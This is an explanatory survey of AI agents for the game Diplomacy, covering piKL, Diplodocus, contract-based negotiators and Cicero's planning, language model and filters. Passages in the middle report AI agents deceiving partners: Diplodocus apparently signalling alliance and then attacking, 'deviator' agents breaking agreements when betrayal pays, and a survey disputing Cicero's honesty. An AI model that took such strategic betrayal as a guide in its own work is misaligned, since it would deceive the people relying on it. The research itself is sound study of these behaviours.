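Conventions may be only part of the explanation, however. Three Diplomacy experts later reviewed games that DORA had played against people, without knowing which agent they were watching. They complained of easily avoidable blunders as well as poor cooperation. DORA had also trained without opponents who held grudges. One expert thought it failed to allow for vindictiveness, and another noticed that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it.

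### How piKL stays close to human play

An agent that only imitates people follows their conventions but plays weakly, while one that only maximises its score may not follow them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combined the two aims in a method called piKL, which assumes that each player wants a high score but is reluctant to depart from what people usually do.

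Let τ(a) be the probability that the imitation policy gives to action a. This policy is the *anchor*. Let Q(a) be the action's expected value and π(a) the probability that the player will choose it. Each player picks the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a)).

The first sum is the player's expected score. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of π from the anchor, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on actions that people rarely choose. λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

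At the best policy, the player can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. Adding probability to action a changes the total at a rate of Q(a) − λ ln(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ, so this quantity must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) e<sup>Q(a)/λ</sup>,

where the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

Suppose England can support France or attack it. People in this position support France 80% of the time, but support is worth 0.1 to England and an attack is worth 0.3.

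| λ | Weight on support | Weight on attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 × e<sup>1</sup> = 2.17 | 0.2 × e<sup>3</sup> = 4.02 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.8 × e<sup>0.1</sup> = 0.88 | 0.2 × e<sup>0.3</sup> = 0.27 | 23% |

With λ at 1, England behaves almost like the average person, who attacks 20% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it usually attacks. The penalty makes a mixture best. When λ is 0.1, attacking 65% of the time is worth 0.18 after the penalty, while copying people exactly and always attacking are each worth about 0.14.

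The formula also preserves human conventions when actions are equally valuable. Two actions with the same value have the same exponential factor, so piKL leaves the human proportions unchanged. If people in France's position move into Munich nine times for every time they support England, and both choices have the same value, piKL keeps the nine-to-one ratio.

The value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they are making the same trade-off, so the program runs the calculation for all seven players together. It simulates the turn repeatedly. Each time, it updates the average value of each action against the moves the others have tried, then applies the formula again.

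Jacob and colleagues tested how well piKL predicted human orders in 226 games that the network hadn't seen. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. DORA predicted only 29.1% of orders correctly. With λ at 0.001, piKL predicted people better than a search without the penalty and was also slightly stronger. In games among a mixed group of eight agents, it scored 32.9%, while the best search without the penalty scored 31.3%.

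The approach also works outside Diplomacy. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and keeps the same human anchor throughout training to stop the agent's policy from drifting away from human conventions. Cicero later used a form of piKL to plan its moves in full-press Diplomacy.

### Diplodocus and its tournament

People differ in how closely they follow custom, so a single λ can't describe them all. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents Diplodocus, which gives each player a range of possible values from 0.0001 to 0.1. If one action is worth one percentage point more than another, a player with λ at 0.1 multiplies the odds of choosing it by only 1.1, while a player with λ at 0.0001 will practically always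 choose it.

Diplodocus itself plays with λ at 0.0001 after the opening turn. But it models the other players as not knowing this and responding to someone whose λ could be anywhere in the range. It therefore plans around what others would expect of it, as well as what it expects of them.

Diplodocus also uses piKL in self-play, in place of DORA's search for an equilibrium. This gives it a value function suited to players who are strong but still play like people. Bakhtin and colleagues contrast Diplodocus with BRBot, an agent trained to best respond to policies that purely imitate people. These policies blunder more than good players do, so BRBot can come to rely on mistakes that a person wouldn't make.

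The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with lower and higher values of λ. They entered both in a 200-game tournament along with BRBot and DORA. Sixty-two people took part, from beginners to experts. Each game had six human players and one agent, and each agent played 50 games. Everybody was anonymous, and the human players knew that one of their opponents was a program but not which one. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, to discourage collusion.

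The table shows part of the ranking of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The Elo rating accounts for the strength of a player's opponents and the powers the player was assigned.

| Rank | Player | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
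| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 7 | Human | 102 | 18% ± 8% | 8 |
| 8 | Human | 96 | 17% ± 3% | 51 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |
| 43 | Human | −187 | 1% ± 1% | 7 |

The margins are one standard error. Both versions of Diplodocus scored well above average, but their lead over the best people and BRBot was too small to be conclusive, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. Two people who played only one or two games had higher average scores. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. DORA finished 32nd, so it did poorly against people as well as against human-like programs.

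### Making alliances with moves

The three experts who criticised DORA reviewed all four agents, and each judged a version of Diplodocus the strongest. They disagreed about how well the Diplodocus versions cooperated. Two thought that Diplodocus-Low signalled alliances clearly and matched its supports to its allies' moves, though one of them added that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which could undo that cooperation. The third found many of Diplodocus-Low's supports meaningless. BRBot made friendly signals to everybody, so no player had a reason to feel chosen.

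*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, of a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Italy moved into an Austrian home centre early, which players would normally take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian units in place, although the support had no tactical use. Zijlstra took these orders as an offer to work together, accepted, and left Austria a little exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

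This apparent deception may not have been planned. Diplodocus chooses its orders afresh each turn and isn't bound by any earlier signal, so supporting Austria could have been its best choice until Austria let down its guard and attacking became better. Zijlstra's account is one person's memory of a few games, and it isn't enough to tell whether the deception was planned.

Zijlstra also describes a signal that was harder to fake. As Germany, usually a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and sent them towards Scandinavia. This left its border with France weak, but most French players didn't exploit the weakness because they saw no threat in a German navy. Fleets are of little use for invading France by land, so building them was good evidence of peaceful intentions towards France, at least for a while. Zijlstra thinks experienced players might score better on average if they copied this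 opening, but finds it uncomfortably risky.

These agents make only narrow inferences about other players. They estimate which orders a player is likely to give, mostly from the board and what has just happened. The agents that search also assume that everybody wants a high score. Under piKL, a player may still take revenge even when it lowers their score, but only because people often do so in similar positions and the anchor reflects it. Diplodocus also applies the same range of λ to all its opponents and doesn't learn that one player is cautious and another is an opportunist.

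Agents that can't speak can signal only through their orders, which can't state conditions or refer to later turns. Suppose France wants to offer to keep its fleet out of the English Channel if England supports an attack on Burgundy next spring. France can only support an English unit now, keep its fleet at home and hope that England draws the right conclusion. The signal uses up a unit's turn, and Germany sees it too. France also can't ask what England wants or explain a move that looked hostile.

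Goff raised a related problem after watching SearchBot, playing Austria, get attacked from the first turns of a game. Goff wrote that luck largely determines who gets attacked early in no-press Diplomacy. When players can talk, they have much more control over whether they are attacked early, and Goff doubted that an agent with good tactics would survive long enough to use them.

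## What happened when agents could make formal offers?

Programs that can't hold a conversation can still negotiate if they share a fixed language of offers. Researchers tried this in Diplomacy long before language models could write the messages. The early programs followed hand-written rules, and later ones either learned to make deals or calculated what each deal would be worth.

### Hand-built negotiators

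*Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* (Kraus and Lehmann, 1988) presented a program that negotiated with human players. It had to choose intermediate goals and decide whether to explain them to possible allies or hide them. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* describes the program as a small government, with a Prime Minister, a Ministry of Defense, a Foreign Office, a Headquarters and an Intelligence module.

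Diplomat's language had four kinds of message: declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. In one example from *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989), England suggests that France cooperate with it against Germany. Diplomat judged general suggestions like this by quick rules of thumb, and kept talking if it saw any chance of gaining. Detailed suggestions required more analysis. If Turkey asked Russia to help it move into Serbia and to move an army from Warsaw to Galicia, Diplomat looked for a complete plan that fitted the request, estimated what each side would gain and compared the plan with its alternatives.

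Diplomat also estimated how loyal each player was and how willing to take risks. Kraus and colleagues examined 63 agreements that it had signed. In 92% of them, Diplomat had correctly predicted whether the ally meant to keep its word. They don't report how many agreements the allies kept, so the figure is hard to interpret. If allies kept nine in ten, a program that trusted everybody would have been right almost as often. They also found that Diplomat played better than an experienced player, but they tested this over 100 seasons, or 50 game years, which is only a handful of games.

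In the 2000s, the Diplomacy Artificial Intelligence Development Environment (DAIDE) gave programs a common language. Its messages come in levels, from alliance proposals at level 10 to explanations at level 130. In 2009, few programs used even level 10.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition later added a Diplomacy league. Dave de Jonge and colleagues reported in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (2018) that no entrant in 2017 or 2018 did significantly better than a program that didn't negotiate. They attributed this to the difficulty of writing a good negotiating algorithm, since their experiments indicated that coalitions matter in the game.

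### Why ordinary learners failed to form alliances

Trial-and-error learning often fails to get around that difficulty, even when a program would profit from alliances. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. In a social dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but greed or fear gives each a reason not to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues call it an *alliance dilemma* when two players in a larger zero-sum game face a social dilemma, given what the other players are doing. They generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player, and 54% contained an alliance dilemma.

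Two of their games show how greed and fear work. In both, three players compete for one point by each choosing A or B, and they split the point if all three choose the same action. In Matching, a player who chooses differently from the other two gets nothing, and the other two split the point. In Odd One Out, the player who differs takes the whole point. Suppose one stubborn player always chooses A.

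| Choices of the other two | Their scores in Matching | Their scores in Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| One chooses A, the other B | 1/2 for A, 0 for B | 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Both choose B | 1/2 each | 0 each |

In Matching, the other two players should both choose B and leave the stubborn player with nothing. But a player who chooses B gets nothing if the partner chooses A, while a player who chooses A always gets at least a third. A is therefore the better choice unless the partner is certain to choose B, so learners that each maximise their own score gradually come to choose A.

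Odd One Out has the opposite trap. Choosing B wins the whole point if the partner chooses A, and choosing A never does better than choosing B. Both learners therefore move towards B, and the stubborn player then wins the point every time. If each learner had chosen A three quarters of the time, they would have averaged 3/8 of a point each.

Hughes and colleagues then tried a longer game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end, regardless of colour, wins one point, which tied players share. If everybody throws away all their chips, each player gets a third of a point. Two players who exchange chips can get half a point each, but a player who gives a chip and gets none back only helps a rival.

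Three ordinary learning agents soon stopped giving gifts, and each ended up with a third of the win. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a program that copied another player's gifts, that player learned to give and the two shared the win. An agent could learn to benefit from a reliable partner, but the agents didn't learn to be reliable partners when they had only each other to play with.

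### Enforceable contracts

Hughes and colleagues next let the agents make contracts. On each turn, an agent could propose a contract naming a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents proposed the same contract, the game forced both to carry it out. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, those two consistently reached a two-way draw that shut out the third. When all three could, they competed for partners, and those that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

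A forced contract removes the need for trust, so Hughes and colleagues also tried one that agents could break. An agent had six turns to deliver what it had promised and lost a point if it failed, which was as much as it could gain by winning the game alone.

The penalty could have discouraged contracts altogether, because untrained agents move at random, break most of their promises, and learn that never signing is safest. To prevent this, the researchers made pairs of agents propose matching contracts some of the time during training. The agents first signed agreements to throw chips away, and later learned that agreements to exchange them brought higher rewards. They still gave less than under forced contracts, probably because partners sometimes failed to deliver.

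### Dividing the gains

Once two players can rely on a deal, they have to decide how to split what it earns. One common yardstick is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley, one of the inventors of So Long Sucker, proposed in 1953. Imagine that the players join a team one at a time, and average over every possible order of arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that its arrival adds to what the team can earn. With n players, it is

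φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all the orders of arrival, S is the set of players who arrived before player i, and v(S) is what that set can earn without anyone else.

*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties have a majority, so if the parties join one at a time, the second always completes it. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 despite the unequal seats. This is the majority game again, and the Shapley value gives a fair split even though no split is stable.

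If the parties instead have 50, 30 and 20 seats, and a majority requires 51, the largest party completes the majority in four of the six orders, and each of the others completes it in one. Their values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The party with 30 seats has no more bargaining power than the one with 20, because both need the largest party.

Bachrach and colleagues trained groups of five agents, each with a numerical weight, to form teams whose weights totaled at least 15. A randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, the deal took effect and agents outside the team got nothing. Otherwise, the game usually continued with another proposer. The trained agents earned 2.5 percentage points more of the reward than a hand-written program that asked for shares in proportion to weight, and 1.8 points more than one that used Shapley values.

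The agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values in most games. But when bargaining power was very unequal, strong agents got less than their Shapley value and weak ones got more. Telling the agents everyone's Shapley value made no difference, so the gap didn't come from agents failing to recognise who was strong. Bachrach and colleagues suspect it came from the rules of the negotiation, or from the agents all learning at once.

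In another version of the task, agents had to walk to a meeting place before they could form a team. The agent with the greatest weight earned much less if it started far away, because the others had time to agree without it.

These agents learned to form teams without the special training that Hughes and colleagues needed, but their problem was easier because an accepted offer took effect at once and nobody could go back on it.

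### How agents judged deals in Diplomacy

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) brought contracts to the full seven-player game. They took the no-press agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained and added two ways of negotiating, without changing the agents' tactics. Each contract is between two players and covers only the coming turn.

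Under the *Mutual Proposal* protocol, the only possible contract is peace. Neither side may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anybody else do so. Peace takes effect if both sides propose it. To decide whether to propose peace to England, a French agent samples the orders all seven players are likely to give, plays them forward by one turn and uses its value function to estimate its chance of winning. It then replaces any French or English orders that would break the peace and estimates its chance again. If peace improves its average chance, the agent proposes it.

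The *Propose-Choose* protocol allows much more detailed deals. A contract specifies every order that both players will give. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example of the kind of terms involved, in which one player must move from Piedmont to Marseilles and may not move from Ruhr to Burgundy, while the other must move from Brest to Gascony. Each agent can propose one contract to each of its six rivals and receive one from each, so it may have 12 to consider. It can choose only one partner, and the deal holds if both sides choose it.

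To find a deal worth proposing, the agent samples possible orders for both sides and tries them in combination, simulating what the other five players might do. It then scores each deal using the *Nash bargaining solution*, which multiplies one side's gain by the other's. A deal scores zero if it leaves either side worse off than having no deal.

Suppose France has a 14% chance of winning without a deal and England has a 16% chance. England can then reach 19% by dealing with Germany instead.

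| Deal | France's chance | England's chance | Score before the German offer | Score after the German offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 17% | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0 |
| B | 17% | 20% | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| C | 16% | 21% | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

France should offer B at first, then the more generous C once England has a better alternative. The agent estimates these alternatives by repeatedly simulating negotiations between every pair of players and updating what each could get elsewhere. It moves its estimates only part of the way to the new values each time, because otherwise the predicted partners could keep switching, as they do in the majority game.

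Kramár and colleagues tested the negotiators in mixed groups with silent agents, playing 10,000 games for each mixture. Negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents under Mutual Proposal and up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more possible partners. If every game had one winner, a ratio of 2.49 with six negotiators and one silent agent would mean that each negotiator won about 16% of games and the silent agent about 6%.

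Both groups used the same networks and the same method of choosing orders, so the agents that could make offers won more because they could coordinate, not because they had better tactics. But their partners were also unusually predictable. Each agent judged what a deal was worth to its partner with the same value function that the partner used, whereas a human partner might judge the position quite differently.

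### Agents that broke their deals

At first, every agent had to keep its contracts. Kramár and colleagues then removed this restriction and introduced two kinds of "deviator", which negotiated as before but could break their contracts.

A Simple Deviator agrees to a contract and then chooses its orders as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract. It compares its best orders overall with its best orders under the contract, and breaks the contract if doing so would give it even a slightly better chance of winning. Simple Deviators clearly outperformed agents that always kept their word, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as those agents.

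The honest agents were easy to exploit because they never learned from a betrayal. An agent could break its promise to one of them each turn and still get another contract the next turn.

### What punishment changed

Kramár and colleagues gave the honest agents two possible responses to a player who breaks a contract with them. For the rest of the game, a Binary Negotiator refuses to deal with that player, while a Sanctioning Agent also tries to hurt that player.

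The Sanctioning Agent normally chooses the orders that give it the best chance of winning, V<sub>i</sub>. After player j betrays it, it maximises V<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>j</sub> instead. Suppose one set of orders gives the agent a 20% chance and the traitor 30%, while another gives them 18% and 22%. The agent normally chooses the first set. After a betrayal it chooses the second, because −4 is better than −10, giving up two percentage points of its own chance to lower the traitor's by eight.

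Refusing to deal with Conditional Deviators greatly reduced their advantage, and in some mixtures of agents eliminated it. Punishing them worked better, and when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

These deviators, however, would make a lasting enemy for a tiny gain, so Kramár and colleagues built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its agreements until a betrayal looks both profitable and safe. It measures the immediate gain in its chance of winning and the danger of retaliation. The danger is low if its partners are weak or if one partner dominates the other players, because a dominant partner would probably oppose the deviator anyway. The researchers tested many combinations of thresholds for the two measures, playing over 40,000 games with each against six Sanctioning Agents.

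| Result for the best Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The advantage from betrayal had almost disappeared. Winning 1.7% more often than the others means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it chose those moments because it was already in a good position, so the betrayals don't account for all of those wins.

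Kramár and colleagues note that human players also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game. But people who know this become more suspicious as the end approaches, whereas a Sanctioning Agent treats every contract as reliable until its partner breaks one. It never estimates the probability that a promise is false. The experiment shows that the threat of punishment can keep agents honest, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise a partner who is about to betray them.

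Punishing others also hurts the punisher, so an agent might do better by leaving it to other agents. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one. If the agents kept learning, they might gradually stop punishing or begin to break contracts themselves. The researchers suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations, might prevent this.

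### What fixed offers leave out

Contracts solve some of the problems of silent play, since two agents can arrange a support order in advance instead of guessing. But the contracts in these experiments last only one turn, so France still can't offer a favour now in return for English support next spring. Three players also can't agree on a joint attack.

The agents also can't explain themselves. If England refuses peace with France, it may be planning an attack, or it may need to pass through a French province to reach Germany. A person would ask which, and would treat the refusal as a warning in the meantime. Kramár and colleagues' agents don't ask, and when they fail to reach a deal, they predict the other player's orders as if nobody had made an offer.

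Agents with a fixed set of contracts can't reassure each other, for similar reasons. Someone playing England who moves a fleet near France can explain that it is heading for Germany and suggest how France might check. These agents can offer peace again, but they can't address the particular fear that makes France hesitate.

Bluffing is more limited too. A deviator can promise a move and make a different one, much as the Russian player does in the rulebook's example. It can't invent a rumour that Germany is about to attack, pretend to be angry or claim to have another offer. These lies work by changing what the listener believes about a third player or about the liar's own intentions, so the liar needs some idea of what the listener already believes.

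Human players also make deliberately vague promises. England might tell France, "I'll help you in the west when I can", which encourages France without committing any particular unit. Diplomat's general suggestions allowed some vagueness, but a contract that lists every order allows none. That precision makes punishment simple for a Sanctioning Agent, which only has to compare a player's orders with the contract. But if England makes its vague promise and then does nothing in the west for two turns, France has to decide whether England has betrayed it, been too busy elsewhere, or never thought it had promised much.

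## How did Cicero connect talk to plans?

Players in full-press Diplomacy negotiate in ordinary language, so a program has to work out which moves a message implies and put its own planned moves into words. Negotiating by formal contract avoids this problem because each offer is already a list of moves. Meta's program Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues presented in *Science* in December 2022, links talk and moves through an *intent*, a set of planned moves for the speaker and the listener. Cicero plans the moves first and then writes a message to fit them.

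### From the board to a message

During each negotiation period, Cicero works through these steps:

1. It predicts every player's orders from the board, the recent orders and its conversations.
2. It adjusts the predictions to reflect what each player stands to gain, then plans its own orders in response.
3. It chooses an intent, made up of its own planned orders and the orders it wants the listener to give.
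4. A language model writes several candidate messages based on the intent.
5. Filters reject candidates that make no sense, contradict the intent or would harm Cicero's position.
6. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, it returns to the first step. When time runs out, it submits its latest planned orders.

Meta AI's 2022 announcement, *CICERO*, describes an example in which Cicero, playing France, plans to enter Burgundy with English support. Cicero might write to England, "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?" If England refuses, Cicero will then predict that this support is less likely, and it may plan a different attack.

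### How messages change the predictions

Bakhtin and colleagues obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included messages, which totaled 12.9 million. The researchers trained a model on this data to predict every player's orders from the board and from the conversations that one player could see.

A model like this is easy to mislead with false messages. In one position, it predicted with about 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium. England had made no such agreement, but the model now predicted a convoy to Belgium with 85% probability. People usually send such messages only after a real agreement, and the researchers suspect that the model treated this correlation as causal.

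The human games also contain a lot of poor play. Noam Brown, who worked on Cicero, said on the podcast No Priors that most of the data came from fairly weak players.

Cicero therefore uses the imitation model only as the anchor for piKL, the planning method that balances a player's expected score against closeness to human behaviour. Russia's false thanks would shift the anchor towards England moving to Belgium, but piKL would shift the prediction back if that move was bad for England.

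As in Diplodocus, players can differ in λ, which sets how closely they follow the anchor. Cicero uses six values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, which allows for partners who may or may not follow through on what they say.

Cicero judges its options with a value function trained on self-play games without messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. The simulated players still made coordinated attacks because they stayed close to the joint moves of human players, who had often been talking to each other. When Bakhtin and colleagues replaced this value function with one trained only on human games, Cicero's average score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

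### What each player has been told

Suppose Cicero is playing Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria. France hasn't seen those messages and shouldn't be able to prepare for the move. But if Cicero predicted all seven players' moves in one calculation, using every message it had read, it would predict France's moves as if France knew the plan.

Cicero avoids this by running a separate calculation for each of its six rivals. The one for France uses only the messages between Italy and France, the board, and the recent orders. Cicero runs piKL for those two players and fills in the other five players' moves from a policy learned in self-play. After 256 rounds of simulation, it has a prediction for France and repeats the process for the next rival.

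This separation lets Cicero predict how a player with a false belief will act. If Italy has told France that its army will stay at home, Cicero's prediction for France starts from that conversation, even if Italy has since agreed on something else with Austria. But the method doesn't specifically account for the possibility that Austria passes the secret on.

The calculation also includes a limited form of second-order theory of mind. Meta AI notes that Cicero predicts what the other players think it will do. When Cicero plays Italy, it predicts France's response by assuming that France expects Italy to act as their conversation suggests and doesn't know Italy's λ. Cicero doesn't use Italy's real plan to make this prediction.

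### Allowing for deals it can't see

Predicting each of the six rivals' moves separately ignores the deals they make with one another. Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, has an army in Munich. A French army in Burgundy could attack Munich or move to Ruhr, and a German army in Kiel could support either move. Cicero predicts an 80% chance that France attacks Munich and a 50% chance that Germany supports that attack rather than the move to Ruhr. If their choices were independent, the chance of a supported attack on Munich would be 80% × 50%, or 40%. But France and Germany can talk, so their orders will probably match.

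Cicero predicts each player's orders separately, then uses its self-play policy to account for how often players coordinate. It draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders from the separate predictions and weights each combination by its probability under the self-play policy, divided by the probability it would have if each player chose independently under that policy.

In this example, suppose the self-play policy gives each matching pair of orders a 45% probability and each mismatched pair 5%. Each French move and each German support then has a probability of 50%, so independent choices would give every pair 25%. The weights are 45/25 = 1.8 for a match and 5/25 = 0.2 for a mismatch.

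| French move | Move that Germany supports | Separate predictions | Weight | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Munich | 40% | 1.8 | 72% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 40% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 10% | 1.8 | 18% |

The danger to Munich is much greater than the separate predictions suggested, so Cicero has more reason to defend it. The correction makes France's and Germany's predicted orders match about as often as players' orders usually do in such positions, but it doesn't show whether the two have made a deal.

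### Choosing its own orders

Cicero now looks for the orders that do best against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit its conversations. If u(a) is the expected score from action a and τ(a) is the anchor's probability for it, Cicero chooses the action with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 ln τ(a).

Suppose Cicero has promised to support France and, given the conversation, the anchor assigns a 90% probability to the support and 1% to a surprise attack on France. The support gets an advantage of 0.003 × ln(90/1), or about 0.0135, so Cicero will attack only if attacking raises its expected score by more than 1.35 percentage points. That is a small margin when the average score is 14.3%, and the formula has no separate term for the trust Cicero would lose.

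### One proposal, three replies

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate Cicero's planning with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, though both would gain by stopping. Cicero has suggested that they stop so that England can focus on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers tried three replies from England.

| England's reply | What Cicero predicts or rejects | What Cicero plans |
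|---|---|---|
| It will leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic | An 85% chance that England withdraws to the North Sea | The fleet withdraws as agreed, and the armies start to leave the coast |
| It can't trust France after fighting it all game | About a 90% chance that England attacks | The fleet attacks Edinburgh, and the armies stay to defend the coast |
| It will leave the Channel if France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving Kiel and Holland would make France too vulnerable | The fleet withdraws, but the armies stay on the coast |

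The board is the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from England's words. England says yes in the first and third replies, but in the third it asks for concessions that would leave France open to attack. Cicero can reject these without deciding whether England is lying, because piKL gives such moves a low value.

### Deciding what to propose

Cicero's own part of an intent is always the orders it currently plans to give. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this to make Cicero more honest and better at coordinating, though they recognised that it could reveal an attack to the victim. Cicero can still change its plan after sending a message. The researchers call its dialogue "largely honest and helpful", but *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, disputes that description.

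For the listener's half, Cicero considers only orders that the listener might plausibly give and that people might plausibly discuss at this point in the conversation. An order counts as plausible if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely order. From these orders, Cicero picks the one that gives it the highest expected score.

Suppose Cicero is playing France and England has three options. Holding its position has a probability of 50%, supporting France has 20%, and abandoning London has 1%. These options would give France expected scores of 20%, 24% and 35%, respectively. Abandoning London falls below the 5% probability cut-off, so Cicero doesn't ask for it. Cicero asks for support instead, provided that people discuss such moves in similar conversations. England might never have considered supporting France, but it has some reason to agree, because piKL gives more weight to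 orders that benefit the player who gives them.

In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero played France and tried to get Tunis, which Turkey refused to give up. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called them impossible targets, Cicero described a sequence of fleet moves that would lead to Rome, and Turkey agreed these were good ideas.

### Attaching intents to human messages

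To learn to write messages from intents, the language model needed example messages labeled with intents, but webDiplomacy records only players' messages and orders. The final orders are a poor guide to what a message meant, because the sender may have been lying or may have changed plans after a later message.

Bakhtin and colleagues defined a message's intent as the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if they exchanged no more messages. They trained another model to predict these orders and tested it on 194 messages they had labelled by hand. For example, if the sender asked a player to move a unit from Munich to Burgundy, the prediction had to include that order. They improved the model in three stages.

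| Version of the model | Predictions that included the labelled orders |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Adding an agreement after the message | 93% |
| Training only on "truthful" exchanges | 97% |

To simulate an agreement, the researchers cut off the conversation after the message proposing the orders and added a line from each player saying they had entered those orders. This made the model predict what would happen if both sides accepted.

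Nobody had marked which messages were lies, so the researchers looked for likely complaints. They used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn", given what the players had said and done. They removed the 5% of examples where this was most likely. "Truthful" therefore means that a complaint was unlikely, and the data could still contain lies that nobody would have noticed. This step added only the last four percentage points.

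The resulting model labelled the human messages with intents. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained Cicero's language model to write each message given its intent, the board and the earlier conversation. This language model has 2.7 billion parameters and had already learned from internet text. Its input also included the writer's skill on a scale of one to five. During play, the planner supplies the intent, and Cicero always sets the skill level to five so that the model imitates roughly the best fifth of players.

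Changing Cicero's intent changes the message it writes. In one position, Cicero plays England and writes to France. If it plans to convoy an army to Belgium, it asks for French support. If it plans to help France take Belgium instead, it offers support. If it plans to go to Norway and move against Russia, it asks what France intends to do about Belgium.

### What the experts thought of the messages

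Two expert players rated unfiltered messages that three versions of the language model wrote in 126 positions. They didn't know which version had written each message.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

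The board made the biggest difference to whether a message fitted the position, while the intent did more to keep it in line with the plan. But both experts had worked on Cicero and had chosen the positions for being interesting, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary turns.

Even the full model often made mistakes. USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* reports that the experts found about 10% of Cicero's messages inconsistent with its plan or the board. The computer scientist Jonathan Gratch commented that this suggests "it's saying a lot of crap". But the experts rated unfiltered messages. Cicero filtered what it sent in real games, so players saw fewer of these mistakes.

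### The filters

Cicero has three main filters, along with simpler rules against insults, repetition and other problems.

| Filter | What it rejects | Result in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Messages that resemble deliberately corrupted text | Caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages |
| Intent | Messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely | Caught 65% of contradictions and rejected 24% of other messages |
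| Value | Messages likely to lower Cicero's expected score | Experts preferred accepted messages to rejected ones 62% of the time |

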